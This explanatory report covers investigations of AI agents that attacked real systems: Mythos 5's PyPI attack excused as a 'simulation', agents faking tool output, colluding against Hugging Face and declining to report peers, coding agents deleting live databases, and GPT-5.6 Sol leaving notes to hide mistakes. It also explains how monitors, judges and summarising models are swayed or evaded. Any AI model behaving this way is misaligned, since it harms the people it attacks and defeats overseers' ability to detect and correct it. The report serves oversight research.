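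Anthropic acknowledges several limits to these experiments. The edits and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Each replay starts from the earlier part of the transcript, so the model may misbehave partly because it is continuing what it had already done. Other language models did much of the grading, and people couldn't check every result. The company is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions. The finding that realistic evidence left the behaviour unchanged is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

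### Asking partway through

Anthropic also cut the Mythos 5 transcript off at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250, when evidence that the internet was real had been building up for more than 200 actions, the figure had fallen to about 15%. It was near zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400.

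An investigator who had questioned the model only later would have found it almost perfectly sincere. The earlier answers suggest that it went ahead while accepting that real harm was possible, and that the doubt disappeared afterwards. The figure rose again to about 40% after the software replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary for the second time. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the answer depended heavily on the text it was given.

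The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question described its answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. It did so in 27% of those answers, compared with 13% of answers to an ordinary follow-up question. Anthropic considers this a modest effect.

Pressing the model for consistency made its answers less reliable. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it switched to claiming complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

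The main weakness of this method is that the wording of a question changes the answer. "What's going on?" often produced a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Each answer is also a new account that the model writes in a situation that never occurred during the run. Contradictory answers can show that at least one isn't an honest report, but not which one.

### Looking inside the model

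The last group of tests tried to avoid relying on the model's statements. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of English. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) the tool's paragraph indicated that the environment was real. The model's surrounding text contained no such doubt. A second tool looked for internal activity that normally comes before words such as "probably" and "perhaps". It found this activity at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation and 8.2% of positions in comparable text.

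Both results would fit a model that was less sure than it sounded, but they are weak evidence. The autoencoder can make things up, so its paragraphs need checking like any other generated text. It also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that this may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The company treats the internal evidence as inconclusive on its own.

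Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is odd, since the company had just retracted a claim drawn from the chain of thought, but it may be sensible when the question is what a model was working on. The resampling results are better evidence of whether the model's stated reason was the real one, because they don't depend on the model describing its own motives accurately.

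None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real people. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic's September diagnosis was biased reasoning combined with recklessness, which the model could have shown without lying. The diagnosis still matters a great deal in practice, because an operational failure calls for better isolation from the internet, while the September diagnosis also calls for changes to the model. A board that had read only the July report might have repaired the test environment and left the model alone.

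### A second investigation of the same excuse

Mythos 5 gave a similar explanation for the attack during AISI's tests, even though AISI had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident for AISI using simulated versions of the test. The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

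According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model wrongly decided that real targets were simulated but never offered a faulty argument that simulated targets were real. Honest confusion would more naturally produce both kinds of mistake, although a model that has spent most of its training in simulations might favor the first kind without any motive.

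Training could well have encouraged that tendency. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application wasn't real, which was true in training. The rate fell as training went on, so the company doesn't think training consistently rewarded the habit, but it did not find a single root cause.

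The two October investigations may have reached different findings on how much a warning helps. The Indian Express reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that this didn't lower the rate of attacks. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's experiments, editing the model's notes before the attack to say that it could harm real people reduced the chance of an attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. The difference between the investigations could be due to timing, since AISI's summaries described a run already in progress, or to the wording of the warnings.

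### When the stated reason isn't the operative one

Simpler experiments had already given investigators reason to doubt a model's account of its motives. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

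They also trained models on tasks where following an irrelevant clue earned full marks. The models learned to use the clue more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of their reasoning texts. Someone reading those texts would usually have found arguments for the answer but no mention of the clue that led to it.

These questions were easy enough for a model to answer without writing out its reasoning, so the results may overstate the problem for long, difficult tasks. Mythos 5's transcript supports this caveat, because its written reasoning helped investigators by including the plan, the moment of doubt and the poor argument that settled that doubt. In July they mistakenly treated the conclusion of that argument as the cause of the attack.

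Based on their study, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also expect invalid justifications to make monitoring harder. In the PyPI run, for example, Mythos 5's talk of a simulation persuaded one of Anthropic's automated monitors as well.

### Confessions

Some agents blame themselves instead. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and rated the severity of its mistake 95 out of 100. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. Its founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's reply, in which it listed the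 rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking.

The press called these replies confessions. People tend to believe a confession because confessing usually harms the speaker, but a coding agent loses nothing by apologising. Its training may well have favoured contrite answers to angry users, in which case the apology is no more credible than an excuse. Even the factual parts need checking, since Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he then restored it.

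In Anthropic's interviews, one pointed question was enough to make Opus 4.7 reverse its account of its own conduct. The model said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to attack the real company. When the researchers then asked who exactly had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model correctly conceded every time that it had no permission. Both accounts came from the same point in the run.

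In another test, the researchers told the internal research model that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against one, then asked whether this was biased. The model agreed at least partly in every answer, and fully in 60% of them.

Models also admit to faults in work they didn't do. When Anthropic placed newer models at key points in transcripts that other models had written, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 admitted nearly every time that the reasoning was biased. Neither had produced that reasoning, so they couldn't have been recalling the motives behind it. They were judging the text, as any outside reader could. A coding agent that explains a deletion afterward may be doing much the same, so its answer can accurately describe what went wrong without being evidence of the cause.

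"I panicked" and "I believed it was a simulation" therefore have the same weakness as evidence of motive, although one sounds like an admission and the other like an excuse. A confession can also distract readers from causes unrelated to the agent's character. Both coding agents had enough access to destroy a live database, and a reader focused on the apology may not ask who gave it to them. Investigators could at least test the Cursor agent's claim that it had guessed. They could replay the run several times from just before the deletion, add a clear statement that the live data would be lost, and count how often the agent still deleted it.

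## Monitors, graders and summarising models that read for the decider

The transcript of Mythos 5's attack through PyPI contains almost 1,900 actions, and few deciders will read anything like it. Companies store transcripts much faster than people can read them, so a model usually reads them first and deciders see what it passes on. Anthropic first had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts for incidents like this one. The July report was based on that search, which missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across those runs in August and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

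Models that read for people may flag suspect actions, score finished work or summarise long records. In each role they also read what the system under review has written, so the system's own account can mislead a decider who never sees it.

### Flagging suspect actions

A monitor automatically flags suspect actions in transcripts. Some of Anthropic's monitors work offline, so they read a run after it has happened and can't block anything. One uses Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a filter. It is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless behaviour. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions and would probably have missed the incident.

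Anthropic then removed the chain of thought, so the monitor saw only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The attack was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the model's reasoning text.

In a hacking exercise, an attack is generally permitted if the target belongs to the exercise. The verdict on Mythos 5 therefore depended on whether its targets were real. The tool results contained plenty of evidence that the targets were real, but Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, this led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted.

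Using Opus 4.8 as the monitor may have made this more likely. When Anthropic tried nine models on the incident transcripts, it also asked them whether the systems they were dealing with were real. On the transcripts of Mythos 5 and the internal research model, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 acknowledged least often that the systems were real, in at most about 22% of answers. Mythos 5.1 did so in about 65% of answers on one transcript and 79% on the other. The models were answering as if they had written the transcripts themselves, which is a different task from monitoring. Still, a monitor closely related to the model it checks may miss the same things that model does.

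The rise from 1% to 50% doesn't prove that the monitor became better at telling harmful actions from permitted ones. A hacking exercise involves a lot of permitted hacking, which a monitor that sees no explanation may flag too. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop people from using its public products for attacks, have this problem. When the company ran them on the models' actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main transcripts, including many turns before the model reached the public internet. They flag so much that Anthropic leaves them off during security exercises. Without a figure for how often the offline monitor flags harmless exercises when it can't see the reasoning, nobody can tell how much of the 50% would be useful.

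Removing the reasoning can also hide an attack. The offline monitor would have caught the internal research model's break-in, but probably only because the model wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. When Anthropic left out the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. The commands and results looked like ordinary progress in an exercise, and it may be hard to tell from them that anyone was harmed. With the reasoning included, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack by Claude Opus 4.7, which had written plainly that its target was a real company.

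A company could run the monitor twice on each transcript, once with the reasoning and once without, and have someone review every transcript that either pass flags. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Transcripts that the monitor flags only without the reasoning deserve particular attention, because in those cases the model's own account changed the monitor's verdict.

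What a monitor is told to look for also affects what it blocks. Anthropic tested another classifier, which checks each proposed action before it runs in the "auto mode" of its coding product. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The classifier's instructions told it not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise, and Anthropic suspects that it let most of the internal model's actions through because the run looked too much like such an exercise.

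### Scoring finished work

A grader, or judge, is a model that decides whether an agent has done its job. Developers use graders' scores to compare systems and decide which version to release, so an agent's text that sways a grader would also affect those decisions.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes agents that carried out tasks in a web browser, and judges that used the agents' actions, reasoning and screenshots to decide whether they had succeeded. One agent reasoned in a confident, manipulative style. It succeeded almost exactly as often as the agent it was compared with, but the judges GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated its success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points respectively. Making an agent reason in a certain style can also change what it does next, as *Gaming the Judge* acknowledges, so the judges may have been reacting partly to different actions.

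*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested a more ordinary kind of account, the closing message an agent writes when it finishes. The agents had written patches (proposed code changes) to fix real problems in public software projects, and each project's own tests showed whether the patch worked. Judges normally saw the problem and the patch but not the test results. For 21 agent configurations and 100 problems, Li had each judge assess the same patch with the agent's closing message, without it, and with a placebo. The placebo helps separate the effect of the agent's report from the effect of extra text.

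The judges were GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An outage removed a fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, from the main analysis. The three judges received 21 × 100 × 3 × 3 = 18,900 requests, and all but five succeeded.

Li had predicted that the messages would lead judges to accept more patches that didn't work, but the results didn't support this. After an adjustment for testing three judges, all three p-values were 1.0. The adjustment multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so even the judge whose result best fitted the prediction must have had an unadjusted value of about a third or more. Chance alone would therefore produce a rise at least as large as that judge's in about a third or more of such experiments.

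A result like this doesn't prove that the messages had no effect. The test looked for an average rise, so it could have missed a small rise or one confined to a few agents. The judges also made many mistakes without seeing the messages, which left less room for the messages to add more. In Li's main study of 35 agents, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash typically accepted about 66% of failed patches from the code alone, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. GPT-6 Sol's rate could still have risen a lot.

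### Why the results may differ

The judges in Li's experiment could read the code they were judging, so if an agent wrote that it had corrected the date conversion, they could check. The monitor reading Mythos 5's transcript had to decide something about the outside world, namely whether certain machines belonged to real companies. A model's account is likely to have more influence when it supplies a fact that the reader needs and can't easily check. The browser judges were in between, since screenshots can show that a page changed without showing that the whole task succeeded.

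The texts also differed. Li's agents came from submissions to a public leaderboard. Nobody had asked them to persuade anyone, and their closing messages were a normal part of the job. If nearly all agents end by saying they have fixed the problem, a judge can safely ignore the claim. The manipulative browser agent used reasoning designed to make a judge predict success. As far as anyone knows, Mythos 5 wasn't writing for a judge, but it referred to a simulation throughout most of a very long transcript, whereas a closing message appears once.

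A judge model released in 2026 might be less swayed by a confident tone than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But Anthropic's monitor was a recent model, so newer models can still be swayed.

These studies changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most. Researchers could use Li's design to help settle this. In some closing messages, they could include a false statement about something the judge can't see, such as "the maintainers have approved this change", and count how many more failed patches the judges accept. It is still unclear whether even ordinary closing messages mislead judges, because confident ones did mislead them in a 2026 study by Advani, which Li cites.

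### When better agents make more convincing mistakes

An agent can mislead a grader without describing its work well. Li found that judges accepted failed patches more often from agents that solved more problems. The rank correlation averaged 0.82 across the three judges, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. On comparable problems, the judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. Eight more agents, built with different software but tested on the same problems, showed the same pattern.

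A plausible explanation is that a capable agent's wrong answer looks more like a right one. Whatever the cause, it is awkward for anyone who uses a judge to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Suppose that both versions really solve 60% of problems, and that the judge accepts 90% of working patches from either. It accepts 40% of the old version's failures, but 60% of the new version's because they look more polished. The judge then reports these success rates:

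- old version: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70
- new version: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

The new version appears to be 8 percentage points better, although it has not improved at all.

The obvious remedy is to measure the judge's error rates on the old version and correct for them. The standard correction subtracts the share of failures the judge accepts, then divides by the gap between its acceptance rates for good and bad work. Applied to the old version it gives the right answer, (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60. Applied to the new version with the old error rates, it gives

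(0.78 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.76

The imaginary improvement has now doubled, from 8 points to 16. Li proves that the division always magnifies this part of the error. In the real data, correcting with the previous version's error rates raised the average error in a comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. A board whose grader was tested on last year's system therefore can't assume the results apply to this year's.

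In one of Li's comparisons, a change of software and settings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the share of problems it solved by 0.4 points according to the projects' tests, which is indistinguishable from no change. GPT-5 mini judged it an improvement of 8 points and GPT-6 Sol an improvement of 9.6, and both results looked statistically clear. Judges declared an upgrade that the tests couldn't confirm in 8 of 60 comparisons. Some of those upgrades may have been real, since the tests favoured the new version in six of the eight, though not by enough to be sure. The danger is mostly overconfidence about small differences, because the judges never reported an improvement where the tests showed a statistically clear decline, and they ranked the 35 agents in broadly the right order.

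Judges can also apply standards that nobody intended. Li gave four judges the conversations of two customer-service agents. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored.

Li relies on each project's tests to tell good patches from bad, but tests can pass a bad patch or fail a good one, and people have not yet independently checked a sample of the patches. Still, errors in the tests would have to match the judges' mistakes quite closely to explain so strong a pattern. Li also registered the study plan in advance in a private repository, so outsiders cannot verify the timing.

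### Summarising a record too long to read

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a hacking test found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to try to learn how the test would be scored.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days on OpenAI's premises to study more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. If each had been only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

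The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so the analysts were, in a sense, reporting partly on other copies of themselves. The rest of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model that the investigators couldn't use.

GPT-5.6 Sol searched every part of every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, examined some transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these documents and checked selected passages themselves.

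The investigators carried out twelve such searches on the whole collection. Altogether the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to follow, and the most important findings often didn't stand out. For three of the searches, the summaries had grown so long that the investigators had no time to read and use much of the latest analysis.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

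One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched the transcripts for anything interesting and returned some useful examples, but also many claims that turned out to be unsupported when checked.

Some of the agents under investigation had learned to fake the output of their own tool calls, so that a transcript would show a result the command hadn't produced. The first search for deception missed this. A later search for tampering found 96 transcripts with faked output but missed several other cases that the investigators knew of.

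The investigators' wording of a search could greatly change the result. One search found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer. A decider who reads either figure in a summary should know which definition it uses.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody had that much time, and the investigators say an inquiry of this kind would have been completely infeasible without AI help. The results improved somewhat as they improved their prompts.

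GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, without questioning it. This was more troubling than the errors described so far, which could have favoured anyone.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request, a proposed change to someone else's code, in a private Hugging Face repository. The change was malicious, but the agent titled it "Draft: CI diagnostics" (CI is continuous integration, the automated testing of new code) and described it as temporary network diagnostics that nobody should merge. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode never clearly stated that the pull request was malicious and deceptive, which METR says made its analysis "substantially misleading".

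The investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, and it replied that the first might have overstated the problem. It said the agent that made the change had approval from the board and, for all that agent knew, might also have had the owner's approval. But the "board" was the message board, so the approval had come from other agents in the same unsanctioned group. A company director who read in a summary that the change "had approval from the board" could easily have thought the board of directors had approved it.

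METR didn't catch either analysis agent lying outright, and has no specific evidence that either played down the deception on purpose. Both seem to have accepted the attackers' description of their own actions, much as Anthropic's monitor accepted that Mythos 5 was in a simulation. Removing the chain of thought would not have solved this, because the innocent description was part of the action. Any text that an agent writes in a file name, a code comment or the title of a change request can serve as an account of its conduct.

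This habit makes some of the investigation's findings less reliable. The analysis agents reported that the attackers often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. That finding is fairly reassuring, and it matched the impression of OpenAI's researchers. But analysts that take the attackers' side would report the same thing even if the attackers had hidden things from people more often, so METR warns that its picture of the attackers' deception may be too charitable. It also warns that the analysts may have made the attackers' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was, which wouldn't make the attackers look more innocent.

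METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied or deliberately misled in its analysis. The investigators noticed no specific instance, but weren't confident they would have detected one. The same model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was off limits, and reading hundreds of transcripts full of such cooperation might have made it more inclined to join in.

### Scoring a relative

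Models also help write and review the official assessments that companies publish about other models. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review the part of Claude Opus 4.7's system card on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview itself includes that model's assessment of its own notable traits. Readers of such a document need to know which model wrote what. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to Mythos Preview because it came from Claude Opus 4.6.

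A reviewer that sees only the draft, whether a model or a person, can check little beyond the draft's internal consistency. If the reviewing model comes from the same developer as the model under assessment, a decider may also wonder whether it tends to favour that developer's models.

Researchers call this tendency self-preference, and Anthropic included a test for it in its alignment assessment of Mythos Preview. Li looked for it in 1,106 runs by four web agents. Human experts had marked each run as a success or failure. One judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accepted failed runs by the agent built on the same model 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks.

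Most of the Claude judge's leniency towards the Claude agent's failures can be explained by failures that looked convincing to everyone, rather than by favouritism. All 15 evaluators in the collection were more lenient towards that agent's failures, by 5.0 points on average, including evaluators with no connection to Claude. A Llama judge was harsher on the Llama agent's failures by 7.9 points, again in line with the other evaluators. The best candidate for real self-preference was a Qwen judge that accepted the Qwen agent's successes 10.8 points more often than other agents'. Of the 14 same-family comparisons between judges and agents, only these three stood out statistically, and in the Llama case the judge was harsher on its own family's agent. Li concludes that self-preference in these data was modest or absent.

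An organisation that uses a related model as a grader can check it for favouritism by comparing its judgements with those of unrelated judges. If a Claude judge and several unrelated judges all favour a Claude system by about the same amount, the cause is probably the system's work. If only the Claude judge favours it, the organisation has a reason to replace that judge.

### Protecting a peer

A judge model might inflate another model's score to protect that model from being shut down, even if the judge shows no preference for its own model family in routine work. Ordinary scoring may not reveal this, and web tasks with nothing at stake for the agents can't test it.

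The Hugging Face transcripts offer some indirect evidence about how models treat one another. The analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 21 did so partly to help their peers or the group. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, because the results would be useful to others. One agent gave up its large remaining budget after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself.

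The agents were also unwilling to report one another. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did. One agent recognised that another was uploading malicious datasets and decided not to get involved, but told no human. A few agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others reasoned that they had no way to report, although they hadn't looked for one.

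Not all of those reasons apply to a model whose job is to report. GPT-5.6 Sol had explicit instructions to find misconduct, and it found hundreds of attackers, dozens of faked transcripts and plans for cheating the test. A model determined to protect its peers would be unlikely to have reported all of this. It may have protected them selectively, by admitting what the investigators were bound to find and softening the rest, but poor judgment would explain the misdescribed change request equally well.

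This doubt applies most to negative findings. An investigator can check a reported attack by reading the passage the analysis agent cites, but checking a report of no serious deception of humans means searching again, with a different model or by hand. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts ended with a negative finding of this kind. Claude reviewed millions of transcripts of Claude models and found no incidents as serious as the four already known. It did find those four again, which shows that it could recognise such cases and would report them. But because the company already knew about them, this is weaker evidence that Claude would find incidents that were harder to recognise.

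## Making the system's own report harder to slant

Models that read transcripts and people who read reports both depend partly on text that the system under review wrote. Developers can try to make that text more accurate by training the system to disclose its faults or by making it answer fixed questions. An organisation can also ask an opponent to write a second account from the same record, or withhold the system's account from the people making the decision.

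### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model was asked to write a confession in which it listed what its answer should have achieved, judged whether it had complied with each point, and noted anything it had been unsure about. During training, a separate grader scored the confession only for honesty. That score didn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated could keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

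In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" or "(18)" to satisfy the grader, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it hadn't met the requirement. The letter would still mislead anyone who didn't see the confession, so a board benefits from this training only if someone passes the confession on.

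The grader of confessions also makes mistakes, so a model might learn to cheat on its confessions too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that models should learn to confess honestly because admitting a fault is easier than hiding it. Suppose a model has written code that passes the tests without doing the job, and that denying this in its confession would fool the grader half the time. If the model instead explains the trick, the grader can easily check the explanation. The model gets more reward on average by confessing as long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

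OpenAI tested this idea by training a model's answers and its confessions with a weak grader. The answers increasingly exploited the grader's mistakes, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of the model's failures.

The argument depends on how well the grader can spot a false denial. If *h* is the probability that it accepts an honest admission and *d* the probability that it accepts a false denial, training favours honesty only when *h* > *d*. When an agent's work is too complex for the grader to check, false denials may succeed almost every time, and training would then no longer favour honesty. An agent could also confess to something trivial and leave out the serious fault.

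### How often confessions fail

In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

Almost all the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training can't do much about such errors. For example, an agent that certifies a faulty proof because it misread a step won't confess the mistake.

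Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, confessed in 7 or 8 of 40 questions to each of four traits it hadn't been trained to have. Two Qwen models did so at most once per trait. One of the traits was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do, so a few of these confessions may have been accurate. Still, the difference between the models suggests that a board should know a model's false-alarm rate before acting on its confession.

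A confession may also omit anything the instruction didn't cover. Barak and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about, and in many of their comparisons a monitor did better with the chain of thought than with the confession. But the chain of thought may become less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. This is a reason to want a second source of information, though it doesn't show that Astra's confessions would be more reliable.

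Other researchers have trained models to disclose their faults in simpler ways. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The habit carried over to a very different setting, where models were told to pursue a harmful goal in secret. Interrogators' detection score rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 means they catch every hidden goal and make no false accusations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights to report faults honestly. Developers switch these weights off while the model does its main work, so training them can't make the model worse at that work.

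### Flagging misbehaviour as it happens

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to report misbehavior while it is happening rather than confess afterward. They collected roughly 400 pairs of runs per model from 45 invented environments, in some of which the agent had instructions to pursue a secret harmful task. They added a call to a reporting tool beside each harmful step and trained the model on the edited runs. They aimed to make reporting so habitual that it would be hard for an agent to misbehave without reporting it.

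The researchers then tested the agents in 15 new environments. The share of runs with a successful, undetected attack fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. False alarms on harmless runs were close to zero. The training also worked when nobody had told the agent to misbehave, such as when it had a chance to blackmail an executive after discovering that he wanted to replace it.

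The alarms were less reliable when the instructions described the secret task as routine compliance work. They might also be less reliable for an agent that calls a stolen login "keeping the work moving." Monitors had different weaknesses, and combining them with the alarms gave the best protection. All three models are much older than the agents companies were deploying in late 2026, so the rates may not apply to those agents.

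### When the report decides the system's fate

OpenAI's training is designed so that confessing never lowers the model's reward. A board that suspends a system because of its confession penalizes it for confessing. The system may keep confessing anyway, since rewards no longer shape its reports once training ends. But if the developer then retrains it to avoid whatever led to the suspension, it may learn to confess less as well as to behave better.

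Suppose the grader accepts 90% of honest admissions and 50% of false denials. Honesty then has an advantage of 0.4. If admitting a fault also brings a penalty worth more than 0.4 on the same scale, denial is the better strategy. *AuditBench* (2026) shows that training can push models towards denial. Models that had been given hidden behaviours, such as flattery, confessed to them less often after being trained not to admit them.

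A board could base penalties only on what the record shows, whether or not the system confessed. That would help, but a confession can still leave the system worse off by showing investigators where to look.

Barak and colleagues ran one test that comes close to the board's situation. They told the model that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse after training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay under the limit. A board would have learned what the model did but not why, and the motive matters more for deciding whether to trust it. But deployment in this test depended on the score, not the confession. In a direct test, researchers would tell the model that a board might retire it because of its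 confession, then compare the confession with the record.

OpenAI's later models are not candid by default. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, during its training GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left notes for later instances on how to conceal its mistakes. Engadget doesn't say whether this model had received confession training, so the episode isn't evidence that such training fails.

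### Asking for named facts

An agent that writes a report freely has to leave most things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared 5,115 agents' reports with their logs and found that a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. At that rate, a report on the billing run's 40 actions would mention about four, and the agent would choose which.

Taraz and colleagues added a paragraph about honesty to their agents' instructions, but it wasn't enough to resolve the conflict between the employee's goal and telling the truth. A question such as "Which tests did you delete?" leaves less room for the motivated reasoning their agents showed, because the agent has to report a fact rather than judge its own honesty.

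A company could require answers to three such questions after every run. In the billing example, accurate answers would look like this:

| Question | Accurate answer | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Which credentials did the agent use, and who gave it each one? | Its own login, and the deployment team's, which nobody gave it | Which customer records it read |
| Which of its actions did a person or system refuse? | The customer database refused its login | Whether the refusal was deliberate or a mistake in its permissions |
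| Which tests did it change, delete or skip? | It deleted one of 25 | That the test checked refund dates |

The agent's first account left out the login and the deleted test. On this form, the agent could omit them only by leaving a blank, which anyone can see, or by writing "none", which the log disproves. The form also limits how the agent can describe the deletion, since the agent has to list the test under "change, delete or skip" and can't simply call it "retired".

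But the manager would not learn from the form that the software may now get refunds wrong. The form also covers only problems that its author thought of. If the agent had copied customer records into a temporary file and left them there, the answers would not show it. An agent could even make the failing test pass by writing the expected refund date directly into the program, and then truthfully report that it had changed no tests.

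When filling in a form, an agent can also describe a violation without calling it one, as agents did in many of the free-form reports from Unfinished-Bench that Lee and colleagues examined. The question about who gave the agent each credential helps here because it prompts the agent to address the missing permission.

### How well forms work

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a short form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. They gave six models 100 tasks each that involved a tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test, and had people judge all 3,600 responses. With ordinary instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction not to make unsupported claims cut this to 9.3%, and requiring the models to fill in the form cut it to 0.8%.

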